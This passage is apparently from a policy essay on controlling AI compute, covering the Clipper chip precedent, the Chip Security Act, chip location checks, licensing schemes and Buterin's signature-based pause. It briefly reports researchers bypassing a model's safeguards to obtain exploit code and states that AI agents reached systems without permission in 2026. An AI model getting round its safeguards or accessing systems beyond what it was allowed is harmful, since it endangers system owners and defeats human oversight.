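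Police and intelligence officials reply that a system that gives them no access has victims too. The FBI's 1992 report warned of an "electronic sanctuary" for criminals beyond the reach of legal process. The computer scientist Dorothy Denning, who advised the FBI, made the case to the public in a *Newsday* article, "The Clipper Chip Will Block Crime", which PRIVACY Forum (1994) circulated along with a response by the cryptographer Ron Rivest. Baker still thinks the NSA was right. He told Jarvis and Martin that criminals and terrorists now misuse strong encryption and that society is only beginning to feel the effects. Jarvis and Martin add that technical critics often answered the wrong question, because officials may have accepted that escrow would create a weakness and still thought that catching criminals was worth it.

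The early evidence favoured the critics. Blaze pointed out that American investigators met encryption in only six of the 3,194 wiretap cases reported for 2010, and that it never stopped them from getting the evidence. They could usually find an unencrypted copy on somebody's computer. Denning herself later said that the FBI had not been having much trouble with encryption when it started the escrow effort. But the 2010 figures predate the spread of end-to-end encryption to ordinary messaging apps, so they are weak evidence on Baker's present-day complaint.

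The government kept trying to read encrypted traffic after key escrow was defeated. In 2013 The New York Times reported, citing documents leaked by Edward Snowden, that the NSA had deliberately weakened an international standard for generating random numbers. Jarvis and Martin think the agency may have invested more in covert access because it had lost the public argument. If they are right, this is an awkward precedent for hardliners on AI, because blocking a public system of control may lead to a secret one that they can neither inspect nor vote against.

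### Clipper and AI chips

The comparison between Clipper and AI chips became a political argument in 2025, when Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, the bill would require advanced AI chips to have security mechanisms, possibly including regular location checks, before export. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law cited Clipper as a warning against weakening security to serve another policy, and Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, has also cited Clipper in opposing such controls. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the bill, calls the comparison misguided because the bill explicitly forbids back doors and a location check does not decrypt anything. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* reports that other supporters point out that iPhones already have similar functions.

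Apple uses hardware controls to keep unauthorised applications off iPhones, and Google uses them to confirm that nobody has tampered with the chips in its data centres, according to the Washington think tank CNAS (2024). Such controls are therefore not unusual, and the strength of the comparison between Clipper and an AI chip depends on which of Clipper's faults the chip would share.

A limit built into AI chips could easily repeat the Clipper chip's secrecy, because chip companies also keep much of their security design confidential. Outsiders could not study Clipper's LEAF properly because its details were classified, and the government learned of the flaw only after it had adopted the standard. Only the keys to a limit need to be secret, so a designer could publish the mechanism and let hostile experts look for mistakes before the chips went on sale.

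The problem of control by one government also applies to AI chips. In an earlier report, CNAS (2024) described an "operating license", a digital key that a chip would need from its manufacturer or a regulator at regular intervals to keep working. If the manufacturer and the regulator were both American, a foreign customer would be in much the same position as a European asked to buy a Clipper phone. Splitting the key between two American agencies would not help, since a single president could pressure both. Buterin's plan, by contrast, would require signatures from rival bodies.

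A design flaw in a mass-produced chip affects every copy, and owners cannot replace hardware as easily as they update software. The flaw Blaze found affected the whole Clipper design, but at worst it let users escape surveillance. A mistake in an AI chip's licensing system might similarly let a developer escape the limit, but it might also let an attacker shut down other people's data centres. Clipper's checksum let the receiving chip test whether a LEAF had the right form, but not whether it contained what the police needed. A compute report would have the same weakness if a verifier tested only its form.

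People who disliked Clipper could download PGP for free and copy it for others. Nobody can copy an advanced chip that way, and CSIS notes that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, made over 90 per cent of the world's most advanced semiconductors as of 2023. A rule for chips therefore has a much better chance of working than a rule for encryption, though smugglers can still weaken it. CSIS also reports allegations that the Chinese company Huawei used front companies to obtain more than 2 million chips from TSMC. For a decentralist, however, Clipper was harmless because people who distrusted the escrow agents could easily use something else, and AI developers would have no comparable alternative.

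The strongest reply from supporters of chip controls concerns privacy. Key escrow was designed to expose the content of conversations, and an agent with the keys could listen without anyone noticing. A compute limit requires only a few facts, such as how much computation a developer has done, and the owner of a data centre would notice if an official wrongly switched it off. This answers the fear of secret surveillance that defeated Clipper. But the holders of an AI shut-off key could stop a developer's work, a power Clipper's keyholders did not have, and a captured regulator might be willing to use it openly.

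## Location checks and shut-off switches in AI chips

Since 2025, American lawmakers have tried to put a control into AI chips to stop smugglers from taking advanced chips to China in breach of US export controls, which is a narrower aim than limiting AI development. Their main bill, the Chip Security Act, focuses on checking where chips are. Nvidia has argued mostly against a stronger control, a switch that can turn a chip off remotely. Location checks don't need such a switch, but a government that ran them might want one for chips that failed.

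### The Chip Security Act

The original House bill, Rep. Huizenga's *Chip Security Act* (2025), gave the Secretary of Commerce 180 days after enactment to require "location verification" mechanisms in covered chips. The Senate bill set the same deadline. According to PolicyRisk, a site that summarises bills, export licence holders would also have to report credible information that a chip had gone to the wrong place or user, or had been tampered with. The Commerce Department would have a year to study further safeguards.

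Later drafts allowed several kinds of location verification. The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), from July, accepted an electronic check, an on-site audit, or a certificate from an American-headquartered company that all its chips were accounted for. An August version (House Rules Committee, 2025) extended the deadline to a year.

In March 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised text of the Chip Security Act 42–0, but reports of its contents differed. ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026) reported that the text did not require companies to install location tracking or remote shut-off, and that the Commerce Department could waive some rules to protect American competitiveness. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*, which relied on a congressional press release,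 reported that it did require location verification. Both reports could be right if an audit counted as verification. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimated that the scheme would cost the government only about $12 million by 2031.

The bill's sponsors have since tried to attach it to the annual National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA). Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* offered a redraft that begins with a government assessment of possible mechanisms. The House passed its version of the NDAA 216 to 212 in July 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA*. The Senate's version already included the Chip Security Act, as The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reported in November. It also included the AI OVERWATCH Act, which would give Congress more oversight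 of chip exports, and the MATCH Act, which would press allies to stop selling chipmaking equipment to China.

None of this was law in early December. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reported that lawmakers were still circulating revised wording, and the White House had not endorsed the bills. In Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026), one campaigner for the bills put the chance of at least a couple of the measures passing at up to 65 per cent.

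Opponents of the bill expect foreign customers to buy other chips. In Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), a former congressman recalls voting in 1998 to put satellites under the same export rules as missiles. Foreign manufacturers responded by building satellites without American parts. He adds that Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, up from more than 300,000 a year earlier. China has other reasons to build its own chips, so the bill would not be the sole cause of a shift to Chinese chips. But the satellite precedent is a problem for any control found only in one country's chips, because such a control gives every buyer who distrusts that country a reason to buy from another.

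### How a chip proves where it is

The electronic check works because no signal can travel faster than light. Suppose a chip is supposed to be in Malaysia. A trusted "landmark" server in Singapore sends it a random number that the server has never used before. The chip signs the number with its secret key, as in any attestation, and because the number is new, nobody can have recorded the reply earlier. The server also measures the time between sending the number and receiving the reply, which limits how far away the chip can be:

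d ≤ v × t / 2

Here d is the distance, v is the speed of the signal and t is the round-trip time. Light in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 200 × 10 / 2 = 1,000 kilometres from the server. Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, so the round trip through fibre between a server in Singapore and a chip in Shenzhen would take at least 26 milliseconds.

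Busy networks, indirect cables and the time needed to sign the number all add delay, which can make a chip look farther away than it is but never nearer. A cautious verifier would assume the signal travels at the speed of light in a vacuum, 300 kilometres per millisecond, because a smuggler might send it partly by radio. A 10-millisecond reply would then mean the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away, which still rules out Shenzhen.

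The method is less useful near a border. Nanning, in southern China, is about 320 kilometres from Hanoi, so a server in Hanoi would have to receive the chip's reply within about 2 milliseconds to rule out Nanning. Using several servers helps, because the chip must be within range of all of them. Engineers have already demonstrated the method on Nvidia's H100 chips, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*.

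The verifier learns which chip replied and how far away it could have been at that moment, but not what the chip was computing or for whom. A data centre in Malaysia could therefore pass every check while renting its chips to a Chinese developer over the internet. The Commerce Department issued a separate rule on such remote access in November 2026.

The check cannot find a smuggled chip either. A disconnected chip does not reply, and the verifier cannot tell whether it is in China, broken or still in its box. A smuggler who managed to extract the chip's secret key could also leave a device with a copy of the key near the server and use the chip elsewhere.

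If a chip did not reply, the authorities could send an inspector, fine the exporter or block further sales to the customer without any control over the chip itself. They would need that control only if they wanted the chip to stop working until it passed the location check.

### Smuggling and Nvidia's tracking software

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in 2025 that there was no evidence of anyone diverting AI chips. On 3 December 2026 he told the Senate Banking Committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*, 2026). Huang maintained that Nvidia had never knowingly broken the rules and blamed a supply chain too complicated to track (The Korea Times, *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing*, 2026).

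Other evidence that smuggling is common had been growing, but its scale is uncertain. Reuters' *US lawmakers ask whether Nvidia CEO's smuggling remarks misled regulators* (2026) reported that in March 2026 the Justice Department charged three men linked to Super Micro Computer, an Nvidia customer, with smuggling technology worth billions of dollars. The charges are unproven. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* describes an investigation in which the non-profit C4ADS identified $13.4 million worth of Nvidia chips moving along regional trade routes. C4ADS also linked $4.6 billion of hardware purchases to Megaspeed, a Singapore company under investigation over suspected diversion, but these purchases do not prove smuggling. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and Huang said that Nvidia had found no proof against the company.

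Nvidia has built its own tracking system, called Fleet Intelligence. Customers install the software themselves, and it estimates where chips are from network delays and the chips' self-reported data. Nvidia introduced it mainly for managing data centres. On 30 November 2026, three days before Huang's Senate appearance, the company announced that it would require "neoclouds" (newer cloud companies that mainly rent out AI chips) outside the United States to use it, according to *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026). The Commerce Department will be able to use the results in its audits, according to *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (IANS, 2026).

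The software covers more than 100,000 chips, and Nvidia also plans physical inspections. But the company has disclosed no penalties for customers who refuse, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. Customers install the software themselves, and smugglers have no reason to do so, so it is most likely to miss the chips that matter most.

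Congress is considering another approach that requires no changes to the chips. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which has passed the Senate but not the House, would pay whistleblowers between 10 and 30 per cent of the fines that result from their information, according to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*. Decentralists should find this easier to accept than a tracking system, because anyone who knows about a smuggling operation can report it and nobody gains control over a computer. It would also help find chips that have stopped responding, if someone knows where they are and wants the reward.

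### Nvidia, China and the H20

The argument about kill switches began while these bills were still proposals. On 31 July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoors in the H20, a less powerful chip that Nvidia had designed for China to comply with American export rules. The regulator cited calls by US lawmakers for tracking features in exported chips, and claims by American experts that Nvidia's technology for location tracking and remote shut-off was already mature. It published no technical evidence that the H20 had location tracking or a remote shut-off. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors allowing remote access or control.

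A few days later Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, published a blog post called *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware.* He argued that a built-in switch would give hackers and hostile states a target and would damage trust in American technology. He cited the Clipper chip as proof that the idea was bad. He rejected a comparison with software for finding a lost phone, because the phone's owner chooses to use it, and compared a kill switch to a car whose dealer keeps a remote control for the parking brake.

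This argument works well against a shut-off switch but is much weaker against a location check. Someone who broke into the landmark server could learn where chips were or falsify the results, but could not stop the chips from working. Nvidia's own software now performs location checks. That doesn't strictly contradict Reber, who had endorsed monitoring that customers choose to use, but a neocloud that must install the software to satisfy its supplier has less choice than the owner of a phone.

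Nvidia also has a commercial interest. Huang has long argued against tighter export controls because he wants American companies to compete in China, and a Chinese customer who fears a remote switch has a good reason to buy from Huawei instead. This helps explain why Reber wrote mostly about kill switches when the bill in Congress was about location, though it doesn't make his security argument wrong.

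The H20 dispute also shows how hard it is to prove that a chip has no secret control. China had its own reasons to favour domestic chips, so its complaint may have been tactical. But a Chinese buyer could not have found out whether the chip had one by examining it from the outside, and Nvidia's assurances would have done little to reassure anyone who suspected that the US government could give the company secret orders.

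### Hardware-enabled guarantees

Aarne, Fist and Withers argue in *Secure, Governable Chips* (CNAS, January 2024) that a control on a chip does not have to be a backdoor. They propose a small secure module on the chip that would enforce a stated rule, such as a requirement for a current licence, without secretly monitoring the user. They concede that today's protections would not stop a well-funded attacker with physical access to the chip, so a rule meant to bind a hostile state would need much stronger hardware.

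With a licence of this kind, nobody needs to be able to send the chip a command to stop, and a renewal can arrive as a file without a live connection. This removes one way for a hacker to attack, but the issuer can still shut the chip down by refusing to renew the licence. A one-year licence gives the owner time to appeal or find another supplier, while a one-week licence gives the issuer almost as much power as a shut-off switch would.

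Later designs are meant to reduce the need for an issuer. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), by Petrie, Aarne, Ammann and Dalrymple, proposes adding a second processor that monitors the AI chip and blocks work that would break an agreed rule. A tamper-resistant enclosure would protect both. The design would be open source, so rival states could check it for hidden functions before agreeing to use it. The second processor could enforce a fixed rule without reporting to anyone or needing permission.

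A published design does not prove that the factory followed it. Buyers could check by taking apart chips picked at random, but this destroys the chips and requires equipment that few organisations have. A fixed rule would also become outdated, as a legal compute threshold does, so the proposal allows updates. But anyone who could sign an update without others' approval could add a shut-off later. To remove that risk, either the rule would have to be permanent or several rival parties would have to approve every change.

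### Who would hold the control

The Chip Security Act has none of these protections against a single controller. The US government would write the rules, choose the acceptable checks and decide when to waive them. Congress and the courts could restrain the president, but no foreign government could.

Recent events suggest decentralists are right to worry about this. After months of lobbying by Huang, the administration agreed in December 2025 to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. According to Lau and colleagues, the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by May 2026, although none had yet shipped. When Nvidia's board let Huang resign in November over his relationship with a former Megaspeed executive whom US officials suspected of working for Chinese intelligence, President Trump pressed the directors to bring him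 back. These events don't prove that anyone has captured export policy, but location checks would not make the policy more impartial, because the same officials would decide how to use the results.

The rules would also apply unequally. The bill covers only exported chips, so Americans at home would be exempt. American allies would be covered, at least under the August 2025 draft, which applied to exports to any foreign country, although the original House bill raised the possibility of larger and faster shipments to partners. The July draft also let American-headquartered companies, but not their foreign competitors, certify their own chips abroad.

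The scheme does better on privacy, because a simple check reveals only where a chip is. Even that location data would give one government a map of other countries' largest AI data centres, which could be useful in a war. Nvidia's software also collects other data, such as the condition of the hardware, so a decentralist would prefer the simpler check.

Mistakes in the location checks would do limited damage as long as the checks weren't connected to a shut-off switch. A false alarm might lead to an inspection or a delayed shipment for an honest customer, but the customer's data centre would keep running. That could change if the study of further safeguards led to stronger controls. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes a worldwide "Pause Button" that would combine location verification with compute caps, expiring licences and remote shutdown of large clusters. Al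 Ramiah, Koopmanschap and their colleagues, who wrote it, are campaigners and researchers, not sponsors of the bill, but their plan shows how a location check could become part of a system that stops computation.

Even if the technology works perfectly, the scheme fails by decentralist standards because one state, the United States, would control it and apply it only to exported chips. Sharing control among rivals could make the hardware more acceptable but would defeat the purpose of the export controls. China might take part in a limit that applied equally to data centres in both countries, but Congress is considering a different policy.

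## The argument that any enforceable limit will be captured

Under the Chip Security Act, one government would write the rules and decide whom to excuse from them. Hardliners expect every enforceable limit on AI to end up this way, even if its designers share control among rivals. They can accept that some models are dangerous and still reject a limit, because they consider the people who would enforce it more dangerous.

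### The critics and their interests

Verdon argued the accelerationist side against Buterin in their debate on a16z crypto's podcast, first aired on 25 March 2026. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) rebroadcast it in April as *Who Controls AI Acceleration?* (2026). One of the main questions was whether anyone can steer technological progress. If nobody can, a limit would not stop dangerous AI but would still give somebody the power to enforce it.

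Verdon's company, Extropic, is developing chips for AI, so a strict hardware rule could hurt his business. But he may not object to every ban. *My thoughts on the Beff Jezos Connor Leahy debate*, a listener's notes on his earlier debate with an AI safety campaigner, reports that he conceded it might be right to ban some technologies.

Eddy Lazzarin, who took part in the March debate and recorded an episode called "The Case Against an AI Pause", is chief technology officer of a16z's cryptocurrency arm. The firm invests in technology companies and crypto tokens, and it discloses that it acts in its own financial interest when it invests in tokens. Erik Voorhees's company, Venice AI, sells private access to AI models. Buterin has an interest on the other side, since he co-founded one of the largest blockchains and his proposed pause could use one.

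David and Daniil Liberman make the economic case against concentrated control in *We watched social media concentrate. The same thing is happening in AI* (2026). They recall working at Snap while Meta, which controlled the audience, copied Snap's main feature and outgrew it. They think compute gives its owners even more power, because people can always start another social network but can't build an AI model without chips. They warn that the next generation may be "choosing between permissions" instead of between models. As a remedy, they recommend decentralized networks for running AI models, like Gonka, which they co-created. The article does not discuss verifiable limits, so it supports only part of the hardliners' case.

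According to Live Bitcoin News (2026), Jake Brukhman, who founded the crypto investment firm CoinFund, wrote in June that AI models had always been a centralizing force and a prime target for government control. He wants public AI on decentralized networks, which would raise the value of the kind of project his firm invests in.

These interests are a good reason to doubt the speakers' forecasts for their own products. They matter less to the argument about capture, which is mainly a claim about how governments behave. At its strongest, that argument has five premises:

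1. To enforce a limit, someone must be able to refuse permission to train or run a model.
2. That power is valuable, so people who want an advantage over their rivals will try to control it.
3. Governments widen their emergency powers and exempt their own armed forces.
4. Verification lets the authorities check developers, but developers can't check the authorities.
5. Concentrated power is a likelier outcome than an AI catastrophe, and a worse one.

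The argument does not assume that the limit's designers have bad intentions, since a dishonest government can inherit the enforcement power ten years after an honest legislature creates it. Someone who accepts the first four premises could still favour a limit if an AI catastrophe would be bad enough, so the hardliners also need the last premise.

### The shutdown of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Brukhman was reacting to an order the US government gave Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, on 12 June 2026. Three days earlier, Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share an underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to selected partners for defensive cybersecurity.

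The US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and one other model for all foreign nationals inside or outside the United States, including the company's own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The order did not cover Americans, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026).

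The order was an "is informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it needs an export licence. Cyber Security News' *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5* reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick relied on a 2018 export control law. The State, Defense and Energy departments review ordinary licence applications, but this order did not need their approval. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told Congress that the order had not gone through a review by other departments.

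The government acted after learning that researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The researchers had got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic, which had an obvious interest in the result, later reported that every other model it tested could produce the same demonstration, including its own much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. Kessler told Congress that the government had relied on its own evaluation of the risks, but the letter had given no specific details, so outsiders could not compare the two assessments.

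The government withdrew the order in two stages. On 26 June it let more than 100 American institutions, including large companies and government agencies, use Mythos 5, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). On 30 June, after 18 days, it lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned to the public the next day. S&P Global described this as a partial reversal, but Lutnick wrote in a letter seen by Reuters that neither model needed an export licence any longer, according to The Straits Times' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models*.

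The government still kept some influence. Anthropic agreed to work with it on releasing future models, give officials expanded early access and set aside computing capacity for government testing. Lutnick also reserved the right to restore the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments, according to LB.ua's *США скасували обмеження щодо доступу для іноземців до найпотужніших ШІ-моделей компанії Anthropic* (2026).

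An executive order of 2 June had created a voluntary process in which developers could show new models to the government up to 30 days before release. Kessler told Congress that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the process. OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 model to a small group of vetted partners at the government's request. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, accepted extensive safety testing but disliked "the government picking the customers". NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that such oversight "should not become the long-term default".

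Hardliners are right to find this alarming. One official took a leading AI model away from users around the world within hours, using a private letter that named a single company. Government agencies were among the first to get Mythos 5 back, while foreign customers had to wait. Semafor reported that European officials were frustrated by their new dependence on Washington. The order failed almost every test of credible neutrality. A dispute over one flaw also gave officials more influence over future models.

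But the order doesn't show that a neutral, verifiable limit would be captured too, because the United States had no such limit. The order restricted access to finished models, and Anthropic remained free to train new ones. It set no compute threshold and didn't require a rival body's agreement. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, points out that even the legal authority was unsettled, since export law deals with things that cross borders and the models stayed in the United States. Officials improvised with an existing law, which they would still have had if every new limit on AI had been rejected.

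It is also uncertain whether this was capture, since the stated purpose was national security. Amazon makes its own AI models, which might suggest that it used the government against a competitor. But it also sells Claude through its cloud service, so it lost business from the shutdown too. The evidence for arbitrary power is much stronger than the evidence for a corrupt motive.

Anthropic and Brukhman drew opposite lessons. Anthropic still wanted the government to be able to block unsafe releases, but through a process set out in law that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Brukhman wanted models that no government could switch off. An open-weight model would have stayed available despite the order, even if the flaw had been catastrophic, because nobody can recall copies that people have already downloaded.

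### The power to refuse

A few companies and governments already have the dangerous power to refuse that a limit is said to create, and this is the best reply to that objection. By the Libermans' own figures, Nvidia has 85 per cent of the market for data centre AI chips, and Amazon, Microsoft and Google together have about 63 per cent of cloud capacity. The Libermans also estimate that the United States controls 75 per cent of the world's high-performance AI compute and China another 15 per cent. A start-up in most other countries therefore needs the consent of a few foreign companies, and indirectly of their governments, to train a large model.

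The brothers also complain that AI companies restrict developers under "safety policies that no independent body can audit". A verifiable limit could address this complaint because outsiders could check whether the same rule applied to everyone.

Hardliners can reply that private power is easier to escape than public power. Nvidia's customers may eventually buy from a competitor, and a small network may grow until people no longer need the big cloud companies. A worldwide legal limit would apply to the competitor and the network as well. This seems right, so the present concentration of power is not enough to justify a limit. The limit would also have to leave the existing powers no stronger.

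Limits do attract people who want an advantage. Buterin cites Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who argued that the United States should race to a decisive lead and then make China sign a protocol limiting its AI hardware. Buterin thinks this could combine the dangers of a race with those of centralization, and would prefer limits that apply equally to everyone. A Chinese official who had read Aschenbrenner would have good reason to distrust any American proposal for a limit, including a fair one.

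A better design could make the power to refuse less attractive to anyone seeking to capture it. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (Carlsmith, 2026) distinguishes "red-lighting", which halts further progress, from "green-lighting", which allows the next step once somebody has judged it safe. Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes for himself, worries that an international body could not approve new models without sharing its members' algorithms and other secrets, which would centralize AI development further. Approving models one by one would also give officials many opportunities to help a friend or delay a rival. A fixed cap would give them far fewer, because officials would only have to measure compliance and respond to violations.

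A fixed cap may not last. Carlsmith points out that research into better algorithms is much harder to monitor than chips. As algorithms improve, any compute that escapes the cap becomes more powerful, so governments might eventually have to lower the cap or decide which safety research to allow. Either choice would bring back some of the discretion that the cap was supposed to remove. Good design can therefore narrow the power to refuse but not abolish it, because someone must be able to enforce the limit against an unwilling developer.

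### Emergency powers and military exemptions

The hardliners' argument about emergency powers has some historical support. American presidents have kept renewing a national emergency over Iran that Jimmy Carter declared in November 1979. The order against Anthropic ended much sooner, but the government reserved the right to repeat it.

Time matters because even a small yearly risk adds up. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance each year that somebody captures a limit. The probability that this happens at least once in n years is:

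P = 1 − 0.95ⁿ

If a limit has a 5 per cent chance of being captured each year, the chance is about 10 per cent over two years and about 64 per cent over twenty. The 5 per cent is only an illustration, but an expiry date is worth having because the risk grows the longer the limit stays in force.

An expiry date is less useful for a standby pause, because letting the law expire would not remove the hardware. The pause itself might last only a year, but the switch that imposes it would stay in the chips for as long as they worked, and somebody could capture it in any of those years. With the same yearly risk, chips that lasted five years would face a 23 per cent chance of capture, even if nobody ever had a legitimate reason to use the switch. Rival keyholders might lower the yearly risk considerably.

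Military exemptions are a harder problem. Buterin himself thinks militaries are the most likely culprits if a superintelligent AI causes a disaster, because they are willing to do frightening things and can easily make mistakes. A limit with a military exemption would therefore not cover the developers he fears most. It would also strengthen armed forces relative to everyone else, since it would restrict only civilians.

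His technical remedy is a signal that keeps either all chips running or none. A government that orders data centres to shut down can easily exempt its army, but such a signal allows no exemptions. This would work against a government that has to buy its chips from a common supplier. A state with its own chip factories could make military chips without the control, and only other states could discover this and respond. A better design can make an exemption harder to grant and easier to notice, but it can't force a great power to obey.

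### Who checks the verifier

Arms control offers precedents for both sides. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty requires countries without nuclear weapons to accept international inspections, while the five nuclear powers it recognises accept them only under voluntary agreements. Verification under this treaty is stricter for the weak than for the strong, as hardliners predict. But in 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy their intermediate-range missiles and let each other's inspectors confirm it. The two countries distrusted each other, and neither could impose one-sided terms. Whether the powerful undergo checks seems to depend on who has bargaining power when the parties write the agreement.

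That is encouraging for a limit between rival states but less so for ordinary people, because Washington and Beijing might inspect each other's data centres and still tell their citizens nothing. A decentralist would also want a public record of every order, including its legal basis, the reasons for it and who approved it. If the government had been required to publish its evidence against Fable 5, independent researchers could have tested Anthropic's claim that weaker models did the same thing.

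A design could therefore answer much of the complaint that only the authorities can see. Developers could prove a few facts about their training runs without exposing the rest, and the authorities would have to publish what they did with those facts. But evidence of abuse doesn't stop the abuse unless a court, a legislature or a rival keyholder is willing to act on what the public learns. Anthropic published its objections within hours of the order in June, but getting the controls lifted took 18 days of negotiation.

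### Tyranny and catastrophe compared

The final premise, that concentrated power is more likely and worse than an AI catastrophe, assumes that power would stay dispersed without a limit. Buterin mainly replies that power would not stay dispersed if AI makes attacking easier than defending. He accepts that decentralized acceleration may avoid dictatorship by the particular group its supporters fear, but he thinks it does nothing to stop a permanent protector from emerging.

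If this is right, refusing a limit today may only postpone it. A government that had just suffered a devastating AI-assisted attack would probably impose controls in a hurry, using whatever law was available and giving little thought to privacy or rival keyholders. The June order was improvised in this way after a much smaller scare.

Buterin's reply is open to abuse, because anyone who wants emergency powers has an incentive to claim that attack is easy and time is short. Buterin himself warns that central authorities are often the source of the danger. He notes that research funded by several governments may have started the Covid pandemic, and that the World Health Organization took years to acknowledge that the virus was airborne. His argument therefore supports speeding up defence, which he also wants, better than it supports giving an authority more power.

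Carlsmith objects more directly that if hardliners admit humanity might realistically need to slow AI down to survive, but still reject any means of doing so, their position for those cases is that "our plan is to die". He thinks the case is strong for "building the brakes", or having the option to slow down if the evidence of danger grows. He also accepts much of the hardliners' worry. International restraint could concentrate power or give an advantage to authoritarian states, and a badly run attempt could cause a backlash without making anyone safer. It could also create an overhang, in which progress builds up during the slowdown and then reaches a society that has not adapted to it. He still thinks the attempt is worth making, but he treats these dangers as risks to weigh against the risk of being unable to slow down.

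A simple inequality shows what the two sides would have to compare. Leaving aside the cost of delaying AI's benefits, a limit is worthwhile if:

a × A > t × T

Here a is how much the limit lowers the probability of an AI catastrophe, and A is how bad that catastrophe would be. t is how much the limit raises the probability of lasting tyranny, and T is how bad that tyranny would be. Suppose a limit cuts the risk of catastrophe from 9 to 6 per cent and raises the risk of tyranny from 5 to 7 per cent. The limit is then worthwhile unless tyranny is more than one and a half times as bad as the catastrophe.

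A limit should be judged by how much it changes each risk, so the hardliners' claim that tyranny is the likelier outcome does not settle whether to accept one. A rise in the risk of tyranny from 30 to 32 per cent counts the same as any other two-point rise. If powerful AI would itself help somebody seize control, a limit might even lower that risk. But a limit that secret developers could easily evade would do little to prevent a catastrophe, and then even a small increase in the risk of tyranny would be too much.

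In 2026 AI agents reached real computer systems without permission. Those incidents were far from a catastrophe, but they mean that loss of control is no longer only a thought experiment. The June order is similar evidence about the state, which used sweeping power over AI and then gave most of it back. Neither shows how likely the extreme outcomes are. A better design can lower the risk that a limit leads to tyranny, and better verification can make the limit more effective against a catastrophe. But no design can settle whether permanent tyranny would be worse than human extinction, or by how much. Someone who thinks it would be many times worse could reasonably reject even a very well-designed limit.

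## Buterin's proposal for a worldwide pause by weekly signature

Buterin designed his soft pause for people who fear the enforcers of a limit as well as the AI. He sketched it briefly in his January 2025 essay to answer the criticism of d/acc he found most compelling. People in AI safety had told him that building defences was a fine plan if strong AI was half a century away. But they said that if human-level AI was three years away, and superintelligence three years after that, somebody would also have to slow down the dangerous work. Buterin conceded that his first essay on d/acc had offered no specific way to do this. He proposed the pause as a fallback in case legal liability proved too weak.

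### How the signatures work

Manufacturers would fit industrial AI hardware with a trusted chip that lets the hardware keep running only if it receives three signatures every week, each from a different major international body. At least one of these bodies would have no military ties. A body that wanted a pause would withhold its signature, and the hardware would stop within a week.

The signed message would need to include the date. Otherwise a data centre could save one week's signatures and reuse them during a pause. The trusted chip would need a reliable clock for the same reason.

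The message would not name any chip, owner or country, so signatures that kept one data centre running would work for all the others. But the three bodies could sign in secret and give the signatures only to a favoured army, whose chips would run while everyone else's stopped. To prevent this, the trusted chip could require a zero-knowledge proof that the signatures were on a blockchain, where anyone could copy them. Buterin would add the proof only "if desired", but without it the ban on exemptions depends on the signers' honesty.

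The plan also protects privacy better than the Chip Security Act's location checks would. Signatures go into a data centre but no information has to come out, so the three bodies would not learn who owned the chips or what the chips were computing. An owner could carry the signatures on a memory stick into a building with no internet connection.

### The size and timing of the cut

If the world's compute were cut evenly by 90 per cent, a training run that takes 17 days on 10,000 H100 chips would have 1,000 chips and take almost six months. With a 99 per cent cut, it would have 100 chips and take nearly five years. Buterin argues that AI quality has depended heavily on compute through several generations of the technology, so a cut this large could decide whether people win a fast-moving fight against a runaway system. He also thinks a year of work in "wartime mode" can be worth a hundred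 years of complacency.

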